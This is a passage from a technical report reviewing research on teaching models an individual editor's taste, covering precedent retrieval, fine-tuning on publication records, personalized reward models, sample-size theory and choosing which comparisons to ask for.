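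A magazine would also have far fewer precedents. CaseLaw's F1 was 83.8% with 40,000 cases but 64.0% with 1,000. An unbalanced library also hurt performance, because the most common label can outvote the others simply by having more cases. When the most common label had four times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 76.5%, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 63.7%. Our editor rejects four essays for every one she accepts, so she might do better to keep equal numbers of each in her library.

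The hardest part may be deciding what counts as similar. If the embedding mostly captures subject matter, the nearest precedents for an essay about an allotment will be other essays about gardens, whether or not they end with a moral. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, CaseLaw classified about 67% correctly when it compared the raw posts and 87% when it compared NoteCap's summaries. But NoteCap had learned to write those summaries from 100,000 annotated posts. A magazine would have to choose its own summary fields, such as how an essay opens and closes, and would miss any feature that nobody had thought of.

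### Taste in publication records

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested how much taste a model can learn through fine-tuning alone. They had a language model rewrite published articles from eight fields as research pitches of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. They labeled each pitch by the standing of the journal that had published the article, using four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, the field of two of the researchers, the experts on the team sorted 19 journals into these tiers.

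The management models were trained on 4,479 pitch-label pairs. For each pitch, a model assigns a probability to each of the four labels. If the correct label gets probability p, the penalty is −ln(p), which is about 1.61 when p is 0.2 and 0.22 when p is 0.8. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty over all the pairs. Training the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

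That small model did best, placing 59.2% of 120 new pitches in the right tier. Guessing would get 25%. Eleven frontier models from early 2026 averaged 31.1%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 38.8%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote got 41.6% on the 89 pitches where it wasn't tied. With 120 pitches, the small model's score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

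The next table shows percent accuracy for all eight fields. The last column shows accuracy on the 10% of pitches each fine-tuned model was most confident about, averaged over three models.

| Field | Training pairs | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5 | 33.5 | 100.0 |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5 | 44.5 | 98.3 |
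| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5 | 31.5 | 98.3 |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5 | 31.9 | 98.3 |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2 | 38.8 | 97.2 |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5 | 35.0 | 81.7 |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5 | 33.5 | 90.0 |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 93.3 |

Accuracy in the last column averages 94.6%, so the models' confidence helped pick out reliable predictions. But a tenth of the pitches is only 20 per model, and only 12 in management. Among the most confident quarter in management, accuracy dropped to between 73% and 80%. The probabilities could also be far off. For the small management model, confidence and accuracy differed by 36 percentage points on average, so a magazine should use such figures to rank essays and not take them literally.

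The editors' low scores don't show that they have worse taste than the model. The researchers asked them how good each idea was but marked their answers against the journal's tier, so an editor who found a top journal's idea dull was marked wrong. The model had also seen thousands of labelled examples, while the editors had seen none. The tier reflects where the authors chose to submit, what several reviewers and editors thought, and how the researchers ranked the journals. In the terms of this report's second section, it is closer to an item mean than to personal taste. A model that learned to predict the tier perfectly could still be a poor guide to what an editor would approve if she dislikes what her field admires.

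### Testing the claim about instructions

Gong and colleagues conclude that unwritten standards "do not survive the channel of explicit instruction", and several of their results support this. In management, the frontier models trailed the fine-tuned models even though their prompt used expert criteria to define novelty and usefulness and to describe each tier. Neither a shorter prompt nor one that named lists of journals for each tier closed the gap. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models on the same record to reason before answering, but these models reached only 40.3%. The standard may be easier to learn from examples than to put into words.

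However, none of the prompts contained an example. The experiment therefore compares a few short instructions with thousands of past decisions. It doesn't test what a model could do with a detailed account of what these journals accept, or with ten pitches from each tier.

The four-tier score also understates the untuned models' ability. A model that ranked every pitch correctly but called them all "strong" would score 25%, the same as guessing. Something like this seems to have happened, since Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier and six of the eleven models never used "limited". When the researchers showed models two pitches and asked which was better, the untuned ones were right 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and 50% for guessing. So the untuned models could already rank the pitches fairly well, and much of their error may have come from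 misplacing the cut-offs between tiers. A fairer test would have them rank all 120 pitches and then divide the ranking into four equal groups.

It is also unclear how much of what the fine-tuned models learned was taste. In psychology, where they did best, the "fair" tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, and the "limited" tier includes journals on religion, ecology and infancy. A model could learn that pitches about happiness are usually "fair" without judging whether any of them is a good idea. Gong and colleagues reply that, if so, untuned models would have done better than chance, since they had access to the same surface cues. But the untuned models had no information about which tier the researchers gave each journal, and most of the prompts were about the idea's value, not where it would appear.

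The fine-tuned management models scored only 32% to 38% on average in the other seven fields. This could be because they had learned which topics go with which journals, or because each field has its own taste. Testing the models on journals left out of the training data would help separate the two explanations.

### An untuned model as referee

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (October 2026), Lu, Luo and Yu got a more favourable result from a model with no special training. They gave GPT-4o each of 276 full finance papers from major 2024 conferences, along with a three-sentence request to referee it, with scores for originality, significance, correctness and clarity, and an overall score. Only 18 of the papers (6.5%) had appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years.

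Papers whose overall score was one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be among them, after allowing for the authors' reputations. This is an increase of 2.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Nearly all of GPT-4o's training data predates the conferences, and it usually answered that it didn't know when asked what had happened to the papers, so it probably wasn't remembering the outcomes.

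The scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. Adding a published referee guide that stresses the importance of the question didn't change this, and the overall score then stopped predicting publication. With GPT-5, correctness again predicted publication, while originality and significance did not. With only 18 published papers, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of originality.

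Both studies can be right, because they gave the models different things to read. Gong and colleagues removed the results and the authors' own prose, which contain most of the evidence about whether a paper is correct and clear. That left mainly the idea, and Lu and colleagues found that an untuned model's opinion of an idea did not predict publication. The studies also used different measures. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper an overall score close to 82 out of 100, so it would probably have failed to sort them into four tiers. The finance study used only the differences between scores, which were enough to raise a 6.5% chance to about 9.4%.

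Untuned models did fairly well at comparing pairs of management pitches, which seems to conflict with the finance result. The management pitches came from journals ranging from the most prestigious to the obscure, while the finance papers had all been accepted by selective conferences, so the finance papers were probably closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

For the magazine, this suggests that an untuned model can reasonably check whether an essay is coherent and well written. It is less likely to predict which competent essays the editor will find interesting. A general instruction to look for interesting essays probably won't help, because it doesn't specify what interests her.

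### Extracting hidden rules from Reddit

If a developer could turn the record into explicit criteria, the editor could read and correct them. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) tried this on comments that moderators had removed from 97 Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017. For each community, the researchers trained a small language model on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. During training, they split each comment at random into two pieces, and the model scored each piece separately and used the sum to predict removal. The model thus learned to score short fragments as well as whole comments. Each model then scored the same list of phrases, which produced a table of how strongly each phrase predicts removal in each community.

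Some of the results can be read as rules. In a community about fantasy football, "should I use" strongly predicted removal, probably because the moderators don't want threads about one person's own team. In a community about video games, place names such as San Francisco scored unusually high, which suggests that the moderators are strict about what counts as off-topic.

The next table shows how well several methods predicted removals. AUC is the chance that a method scores a removed comment higher than a surviving one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

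| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on the community's full comments | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Scores for three-word phrases only | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, told the community's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the community's official rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Half of the comments had been removed, so a program that removed everything would have an F1 of 0.67. The last three F1 scores are barely better, so AUC is more informative here. Measured by AUC, short phrases recovered a good part of the fine-tuned model's performance, while the official rules made ChatGPT worse on average. The rules did help in some communities, such as fantasy football, where they raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, but the fine-tuned model reached 0.82 there. So written rules can capture some of what moderators want, but these rules left out a good deal of it. Today's models may use such rules better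 than the version of ChatGPT in that study.

Extraction also exposed patterns that moderators might not want to repeat. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator, and 16 of 60 community models flagged every one. Moderators in many communities had removed nearly all comments with that word, perhaps because most were complaints. A fine-tuned model would continue the practice. Moderators who saw "mod" in the table could decide whether they had meant to ban the subject.

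A phrase's score still explains little about why an editor accepted or rejected an essay, and no single phrase marks an essay that ends with a moral. The magazine would do better to have a current language model compare accepted and rejected essays and propose criteria in full sentences, such as "rejects essays whose last paragraph states a lesson". The developer could then keep only the criteria that correctly predict decisions left out of the comparison, and the editor could strike out any she doesn't recognise.

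### Predicting one judge at a time

The journals and Reddit communities above combine the decisions of many people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses past decisions to predict how individual US Supreme Court justices will decide. A language model read each opinion a justice had written before the case being predicted and answered 14 questions about it, such as whether it relied on a law's text or its purpose. The researchers coded one side of each question as −1 and the other as +1, then averaged the answers over the justice's earlier opinions to form a profile. A model received this profile and the facts of the new case, but not the justice's name, and predicted whether the justice would answer the central legal question yes or no.

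Each of the 110 test cases had a majority opinion and a dissent that gave opposite answers. A model without a profile receives the same input for both opinions and gives the same answer, so it is right exactly half the time. With profiles, ten models averaged 61.7% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%. Giving more weight to recent opinions helped slightly, but using only the most recent evidence on each question was worse than averaging.

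The models had probably memorized many of the rulings, since their answers without a profile matched the Court's actual decision 90.9% of the time. Dissents are therefore the more interesting test, because the justice disagreed with the answer the model would otherwise have given. Profiles raised accuracy on dissents from 9.1% to 40.6% but lowered it on majority opinions from 90.9% to 82.9%. An editor's unusual verdicts may be similarly hard to predict, because a model has to rely on information about her rather than on what most people would think.

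Justices also leave a much better record than editors do. They explain each decision at length, and the profiles came from those explanations, whereas an editor usually sends a rejected writer two polite sentences that would fit any essay. Even with full opinions to read, the three law-trained annotators in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed on the 14 questions only 69% of the time when compared in pairs. If the editor wants a model to learn her reasons, brief, honest notes in a private log would be more useful than her rejection letters.

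### What the record leaves out

Some decisions have little to do with the item. The editor may turn down a good essay about beekeeping because the last issue already had one, and a model trained only on the essay and the verdict may learn to predict that she will reject essays on the subject. The Reddit data has a similar gap, because it leaves out the posts that the removed comments replied to. In the study of journals, a strong idea may have ended up in a minor journal because the authors carried it out badly. Gong and colleagues point out that this limits accuracy, since even a perfect judge of ideas would get some labels wrong. The magazine could avoid part of the problem by marking decisions that depended on space, money or timing and leaving them out of the training data.

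A record of past decisions also omits work that was never submitted. If the guidelines rule out footnotes, most writers who use them will send their essays elsewhere, and the editor's decisions won't show what she would do with a brilliant essay that had footnotes. The gap is worse in the journal study, because every pitch came from an article that some journal had accepted. Its models learned to tell journals apart without any examples of manuscripts that nobody would publish. Once a model screens the magazine's submissions, the record will also lack the editor's verdict on the essays the model rejects.

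Standards also change. When Gong and colleagues trained one management model on articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. It predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often, perhaps because the top journals have become harder to get into. The older training set was also about a quarter smaller, which may explain part of the drop. This matters for a small magazine, which collects decisions slowly. If the editor reads 200 submissions for each quarterly issue, she will need more than five years to make 4,479 decisions, and by then she may no longer agree with the early ones.

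The editor may also regret some decisions she made only last month. A model can't distinguish these from the decisions she stands by, so it will learn from both. Checking every past decision would take too long, but a system that looks up precedents can count how often it uses each one. The editor could reread the 20 it uses most often and relabel any she would now decide differently.

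## Learning one person's preferences from few ratings

A new magazine has no past decisions to learn from. Its editor might agree to spend an afternoon comparing thirty pairs of essays, but each choice gives at most one bit of information, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) point out in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. A reward model is usually a language model with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If training adjusts them all to fit thirty choices, the model will probably memorise those essays without learning what the editor liked about them.

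Most methods deal with having few ratings from the editor by first learning from many other raters how people's preferences tend to differ, and then estimating where she falls within that range. If people mostly differ in how much they like humour and how much they like concrete detail, the model has to learn only two numbers about her.

### Two numbers for each editor

Suppose a model scores every essay for concrete detail and for humour. Draft A scores 1 point higher than draft B on detail and 0.5 points higher on humour. An editor with the weights (2, −1) likes detail and dislikes humour, so her score for A is higher by 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5. The Bradley–Terry formula from the first section gives the probability that she will choose A as σ(1.5) ≈ 82%. For another editor, with the weights (−1, 1), the difference is −0.5 and the probability is 38%.

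This is a low-rank reward model:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the response, f(x, y) is the list of feature scores and w_u is the list of rater u's weights. As with the output heads in the third section, everyone's comparisons train f, but only rater u's comparisons determine w_u. The features don't usually have names such as "humour", because the neural network learns whichever features best predict the choices in the training data.

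Now suppose the model starts with the weights (2, −1) and has to learn that the editor's real weights are (−1, 1). She compares A and B and chooses B. One step of training changes the weights to

w_new = w − α × P(A) × d

where d is the difference in features, (1, 0.5), P(A) is the predicted chance of A and α sets the size of the step. With α = 1, the weights become about (1.18, −1.41), and the predicted chance of A falls from 82% to 62%. The prediction has improved, but the weight for humour has moved further from its true value. Draft B had less humour as well as less detail, so training counted her choice against both. Comparing a detailed, solemn draft with a vague, funny one would correct this, so it matters which drafts she compares as well as how many.

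LoRe (2025), a low-rank model, requires each rater's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, which rules out both editors above. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested LoRe on simulated raters with opposing tastes. With one feature, its accuracy was 50.9%, about as good as guessing, while a model that allowed negative weights reached 89.0%. LoRe reached 88.8% with two features, because the second could be the reverse of the first.

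A developer can also use features with names, as Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) did in *FaST*. They gave a language model a questionnaire of about 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and had it propose 20 ways in which the answers differed, such as how playful they were. A smaller model scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. Only 20 weights then had to be learned for each person, with a formula that extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

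P(answer j) = e^(R_j) / (e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_K))

where R_j is the person's weighted score for answer j. The method did best overall among those in the study, but GPT-4o supplied all the preferences by playing fantasy characters and users with assigned tastes. It may work less well for people. Its advantage for a magazine is that the editor could read her weights and object to them.

### Other ways to fit one rater

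The next table compares the main families of methods.

| Method | Score of text y for rater u | What the rater's comparisons determine |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | r_u(x, y) | Every parameter of r_u |
| Shared model with a rater code | r(x, y, c_u) | The code c_u, a short list of numbers |
| Variational preference learning | r(x, y, z_u) | A probability distribution for the code z_u |
| Low-rank model | w_u · f(x, y) | The weights w_u |
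| Meta-learning | w_u · f(x, y), with w_u starting at w₀ | A small change from w₀ |
| Test-time training | r(x, y; W_u) | A small block of the model's parameters, W_u |
| Prompting | r(x, y, H_u) | The examples or summary H_u in the prompt |

A separate model learns only from its own rater, so other people's tastes can't distort it, but it also gets no help from them. The rater code is the embedding described in the third section. Dong and colleagues tested a version with the penalty

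−α log P(choice, given the rater's code) − (1 − α) log P(choice, given a generic code)

The generic term makes every comparison contribute to a shared estimate of what people like. But a new editor has no code, and the method has no quick way to infer one.

Variational preference learning solves this with an encoder, a network that reads the editor's comparisons and outputs a range of plausible codes, wide if it has little to go on. Another network then scores texts using those codes. Training minimises

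−E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] + β × KL(q(z), p(z))

where y⁺ is the text that the rater chose, y⁻ is the one she rejected, and E is the average over plausible codes. The KL term measures how far the rater's distribution q is from a standard distribution p, so it discourages confident guesses from thin evidence. If the evidence is very thin, the encoder may give everybody nearly the same distribution, and the model stops being personal.

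Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine this idea with a low-rank model. Their encoder makes an estimate from each comparison and gives more weight to the surer ones. If one comparison suggests a value of 2 with a variance of 1, and another suggests −1 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is

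(2/1 − 1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.4

with a variance of 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The system then compares the result with several typical tastes that it learned from all the raters, and sets the weights according to how close each one is. One drawback is that the combined variance would be the same if the two comparisons had agreed. The formula doesn't register contradictions unless the encoder has already marked the individual comparisons as uncertain.

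Meta-learning looks for a starting point from which a few comparisons go a long way. In Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, the new rater's weights are

w_u = w₀ − α∇L_u(w₀)

where L_u is the penalty for mispredicting her comparisons and ∇L_u is the direction in which that penalty rises fastest. Training rehearses this step on known raters. It adapts the weights to a tenth of a rater's comparisons, tests them on the rest, and then adjusts w₀ and the features so that the adaptation would have worked better. For the two editors above, (0.5, 0) would be a better starting point than either editor's own weights, because it is halfway between them.

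Test-time training changes some of the language model's own parameters as it reads the editor's comparisons. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, use the update

W_u = W₀ + η Σ v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected texts, v is a direction associated with high scores, and η sets the size of the change. In the simplest case, a new draft's score changes in proportion to Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k, where k represents the new draft. So the draft gains if it resembles the essays she chose more than the ones she rejected, much as in a vote among precedents. If she had made the opposite choice every time, the change would be exactly reversed.

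Prompting is the easiest method because it needs no training for the new rater, but the model may not use the rater's choices properly. Wang's team trained small language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, to predict simulated users' choices from past comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt, so that it described a user with the opposite taste. The swap left 86% of the models' originally correct predictions unchanged. With test-time training, it changed 78% of originally correct predictions.

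The prompted models did use the examples. On one dataset, past comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. The models may have used the examples to recognise a user's usual subjects without learning which replies the user liked. Having the model summarise the user's preferences first didn't help in these tests. Larger models may follow the labels better. A magazine could check this by swapping the labels on the editor's examples and seeing whether the model's verdicts change.

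### How many comparisons are enough

The number of comparisons needed depends mostly on how many features matter to the editor. Suppose a text has d features and her score is a weighted sum of them. Yao and colleagues start from a known result: if any feature might matter, the smallest achievable error after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to d/n. They prove that if only k features matter, it shrinks in proportion to

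k log(d/k) / n

even if nobody knows in advance which k they are. Eldagla's team used a language model that represents each text by 4,096 numbers. If five of these mattered, k log(d/k) would be about 34, or roughly 120 times smaller than 4,096. Doubling the number of available features would raise it only to 37, but doubling the number that matter would raise it to 60.

The result leaves out constant factors, which can be large, so the 34 is not a number of comparisons. In one example from the paper, the factor in the proven upper limit on the error is nearly 1,300. The theorem shows how the number of comparisons needed grows, but it guarantees nothing for an editor who makes only thirty, because at that point the limit is far larger than any error the model could make.

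The result also depends on strong assumptions. The features must be fixed and known, the score must be a weighted sum of them, and all but k of the weights must be exactly zero. The weights and the differences between texts must be bounded, and the editor's choices must follow a formula such as Bradley–Terry. If her dislike of closing morals isn't a combination of a few available features, the result doesn't apply. The error is measured on the pairs she compared, so the result doesn't directly limit mistakes on new essays.

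The method that achieves the best rate is also impractical because it tries every possible set of k features, and with 4,096 features and k = 5 there are about 10 quadrillion sets. A common substitute penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. It comes close to the best rate if the features aren't too strongly correlated. Low-rank models instead use data from other raters to replace thousands of features with a handful before the editor compares anything.

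### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. The set of Reddit summaries mentioned in the first section recorded choices by real people, the five most active raters. The other two datasets were simulated. P-SOUPS contained artificial users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models served as the users, and the reply each model scored higher counted as its choice.

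For the real raters, nearly all the methods performed about as well as one shared model. Personalizing could add little because each of the five raters agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of comparisons. The exception, a method that put the rater's three most relevant past comparisons in the prompt, did little better than guessing on every dataset, perhaps because its language model dated from 2023 and had only 7 billion parameters.

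The choice of method mattered much more for simulated users. When those users strongly disagreed with each other, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods. The shared model with a learned rater code did best, beating the second-place separate models by up to 6%. But the separate models had far more data than any editor would provide, since the datasets held 53,000 to 333,000 comparisons for only five to eight users.

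Dong's team also gave the methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new user. Group preference optimisation, another form of meta-learning, did best. It adds a small network that learns from many users how to predict a person's choice from a few of their earlier ones. With 30 to 300 comparisons, it was nearly as accurate as separate models trained on 100,000. Giving a new user the model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly better than using the shared model.

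This is the most encouraging result for a magazine with thirty comparisons, but all the new users were simulated. Their choices were always consistent, and their preferences came from reward models that score text in much the same way as the model learning to predict them.

One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model mostly failed to predict that user's choices, while separate models succeeded. The model with rater codes had the best average accuracy but succeeded only partly for this user. An editor with unusual taste therefore shouldn't choose a method by its average accuracy.

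Training on one person's preferences can also damage a reward model's existing abilities. Dong's team started with a reward model trained to judge safety and reasoning, then trained it on individual users' comparisons. Its accuracy on a general test of those abilities fell by up to 20% with the simulated users' comparisons but stayed about the same with the Reddit raters'. A model trained on the editor's taste could also get worse at noticing that an essay on foraging recommends a toxic mushroom, so the magazine should leave that check to a separate model.

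### What happened with real raters

PRISM and Community Alignment are harder tests because they record the choices of many real people. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies, often on questions about values. Community Alignment has 15,000 participants in five countries. The next table compares the percent accuracy of one shared model with that of the best personal method in each study. Guessing would get 50%.

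| Raters | Dataset | Study | Shared model | Best personal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| Real | PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.1 | 61.8 |
| Real | Reddit summaries | Cai and colleagues | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Real | Reddit summaries | Lee and colleagues | 60.9 | 62.9 |
| Real | Community Alignment | Eldagla and colleagues | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Simulated | PersonalLLM | Lee and colleagues | 90.4 | 95.3 |
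| Simulated | PersonalLLM | Wang and colleagues | 48.8 | 61.3 |
| Simulated | UF-P-2 | Wang and colleagues | 49.9 | 75.4 |

The personalized methods gained between 5 and 26 percentage points on simulated users but no more than 2 on real people. Accuracy on the same dataset varies between studies partly because they used different language models.

Even the small gains on real raters may not all come from learning personal taste. The meta-learning method's result on PRISM used a newer base model than most of its rivals. With the older base model, the method scored 64.9%, only half a point above the shared model. Using more than two features made no noticeable difference. Lee's team tested its method on new PRISM raters with between one and nine comparisons each. The method's lead over the next best was largest, at 1.9 points, with just one comparison. A single comparison reveals very little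 about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from better general predictions.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this directly by splitting each rater's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. For Community Alignment, they used 200 people with at least 50 comparisons each and typically about 225. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The personal part didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, replacing a person's weights with a random stranger's made almost no difference.

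The researchers also learned personal weights for 60 new people from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. These never beat the shared weights. With five comparisons, the personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because the model was fitting noise.

A failure like this could mean that the method can't detect personal taste at all. To check, the researchers planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data, with half the users liking a certain quality and half disliking it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method could find a strong, simple taste with the same amount of data. It might still miss weaker tastes, or tastes that the language model's representation of the text doesn't capture.

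The inconsistency of some PRISM participants, described in the second section, may partly explain this. An editor's preferences may be steadier and easier to learn, but none of these studies included anyone like her.

Averages can also hide raters whose preferences the model predicts poorly. On PRISM, the meta-learning method was right only about 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of people. Chance could account for most of this low accuracy. If the model were 65% accurate for everybody and each person had 15 test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%. Giving harder-to-predict raters more influence during training raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth by less than one percentage point.

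Some earlier results were wrong because of a simpler problem with data formatting. The software released with LoRe stored chosen replies as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. After Eldagla's team fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. A magazine could make a similar mistake by keeping accepted essays in their edited form and rejected ones as submitted.

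### When the model knows the criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,830 questions by different people, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those criteria and one meant to avoid them. Human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second about 1.5. The askers didn't choose between the answers themselves, so the test relies on their lists rather than their actual choices.

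The best reward model scored between 72.4% and 75.9%, depending on the subject. The main test withheld each person's history, so these scores don't measure how well the model learned from it. The models could still beat guessing because many personal criteria are also common sense. The avoided answers were also somewhat less helpful in general, at about 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.9. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but it may have had an advantage because it had written all the answers.

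Adding people's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy on average. Using a separate model to first turn that history into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original score. Given the person's true criteria, Gemini was right 98% to 99% of the time.

So models easily applied stated criteria to these answers but struggled to infer the criteria from someone's history. If the editor can say that she dislikes essays that end with a moral, one sentence in her guide may help a model more than dozens of comparisons would. However, her criteria for a good essay may be vaguer than the ones tested here, and the two answers in each pair were written to differ sharply on those criteria.

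### An editor unlike the other raters

Learning from other raters can fail completely if the editor cares about something on which those raters don't differ. Suppose draft A ends with a moral and B doesn't, but they otherwise differ as before. Suppose also that the first editor has a third weight of −4 for closing morals. Her score for A is now 2.5 lower than her score for B (2 − 0.5 − 4 = −2.5), so she has an 8% chance of choosing A. A model that includes only detail and humour still predicts 82%.

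More comparisons won't add the missing feature. If essays with closing morals also tend to be detailed, the model may predict that she dislikes detail and start rejecting detailed essays she would have loved.

Methods that require weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, such as LoRe and the method from Lee's team, have a stricter limit. They score drafts for any rater using a weighted average of a few typical tastes. If all of those tastes favour draft A, the model will predict A for every editor, whatever she has chosen before. Allowing negative weights lets a model reverse a taste it has learned but not add a new one.

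The studies above provide little evidence about this problem. The simulated newcomers in PersonalLLM are different mixtures of the same reward models that produced the training users. The real newcomers were chosen at random from the same pool of participants as the training users. An editor with decades of experience may differ from paid raters of chatbot replies in ways that neither kind of test covers.

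If the prediction model keeps wrongly predicting that the editor will like certain essays, someone at the magazine can read them and notice that they end with a moral. The magazine can add this missing feature by having a language model score every essay for how strongly it ends with one. The prediction model can then learn the feature's weight from the editor's comparisons alone. The method with named features could find this feature automatically, but only if some of the sample texts end with a moral and others don't.

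The magazine also has to test whether the personal model predicts her choices better than a shared one, using comparisons kept out of training. With thirty test comparisons, a measured accuracy of 65% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 350 comparisons, far more than she gave to train the model.

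## When to go back and ask the stakeholder

Every verdict or comparison a system requests takes time the editor could spend editing. Suppose she agrees to look at 60 essays for each issue besides those that pass the screen. The magazine can use them to teach the model her taste, to let her decide doubtful cases, or to check the model's work. The best essays for one purpose are often a poor choice for another.

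### Picking the next question

A system can choose its questions by keeping several hypotheses about the stakeholder's taste and asking about essays for which those hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose it has four hypotheses, each with a probability of 25%: she cares mainly about concrete detail, about humour, about avoiding closing morals, or about brevity. Suppose also that she follows her main concern 90% of the time. The table shows her chance of choosing draft A under each hypothesis, for four pairs of drafts the system could show her.

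| How draft A differs from draft B | Detail | Humour | No morals | Brevity | Overall chance of A | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better in all four respects | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| More detailed, funnier and shorter, but ends with a moral | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 0.41 bits |
| More detailed and funnier, but longer and ends with a moral | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
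| No difference in any of the four | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The last column is

H(overall chance of A) − average of H(chance of A under each hypothesis)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain a choice between two options is. For the third pair, H(0.5) is 1 and H(0.9) is about 0.47, which leaves 0.53. Her answer to the fourth pair is just as hard to predict, but every hypothesis expects a coin toss, so it can't favour any of them.

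The system therefore shows her the third pair, and she chooses B. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Detail and humour fall to 5% each, while avoiding morals and brevity rise to 45% each. A good next question would be whether she prefers a short draft with a moral or a long one without. The same principle applies to a low-rank model, where every possible set of weights is a hypothesis.

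### Tests with real and simulated people

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for one answer the person will like, without trying to learn their whole taste. It shows the person the answer that currently looks best beside the rival that could beat it by the most under any remaining hypothesis. It stops when no rival could lead by more than a set amount. The system assumes the person's choices are always correct, so it discards every hypothesis that contradicts one. In the example above, the probabilities of detail and humour would fall to zero after one answer. This saves questions, but one mistaken choice by the editor could eliminate the correct hypothesis.

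The researchers recruited 960 people online. Half played a persona described in a few words, and the other half followed their own preferences. Participants compared pairs of meal suggestions or pictures of a video game hero, then compared the system's final pick with the model's standard answer. The table shows how often people following their own preferences liked the final pick better.

| Task and number of questions | Random pick, no questions | Randomly chosen questions | System's questions |
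|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Meals, 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Pictures, 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Pictures, 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all. The last two columns have margins of error of six to eight percentage points, so the system's lead over random questions could be chance, especially for pictures. Its lead was 6 to 11 points among people playing a persona, who had a clear description to follow. The questions and the final pick also used the same 20 meals or 40 pictures, so the study doesn't show how well ten questions would predict an editor's reaction to new essays.

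In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their system only on simulated users. The system asks directly how much a user wants something, such as humour, and predicts other preferences using patterns learned from other users' full profiles. For example, if a user dislikes a conversational tone, it predicts that they will like formal definitions. The researchers scored its responses on a scale from 0 for a generic response to 100 for one written with full knowledge of the user. Without any questions, responses written for a user with average preferences scored between 72 and 82 in four subject areas. Asking five questions raised this by only 4 to 6 points, and five well-chosen questions did about as well as six random ones.

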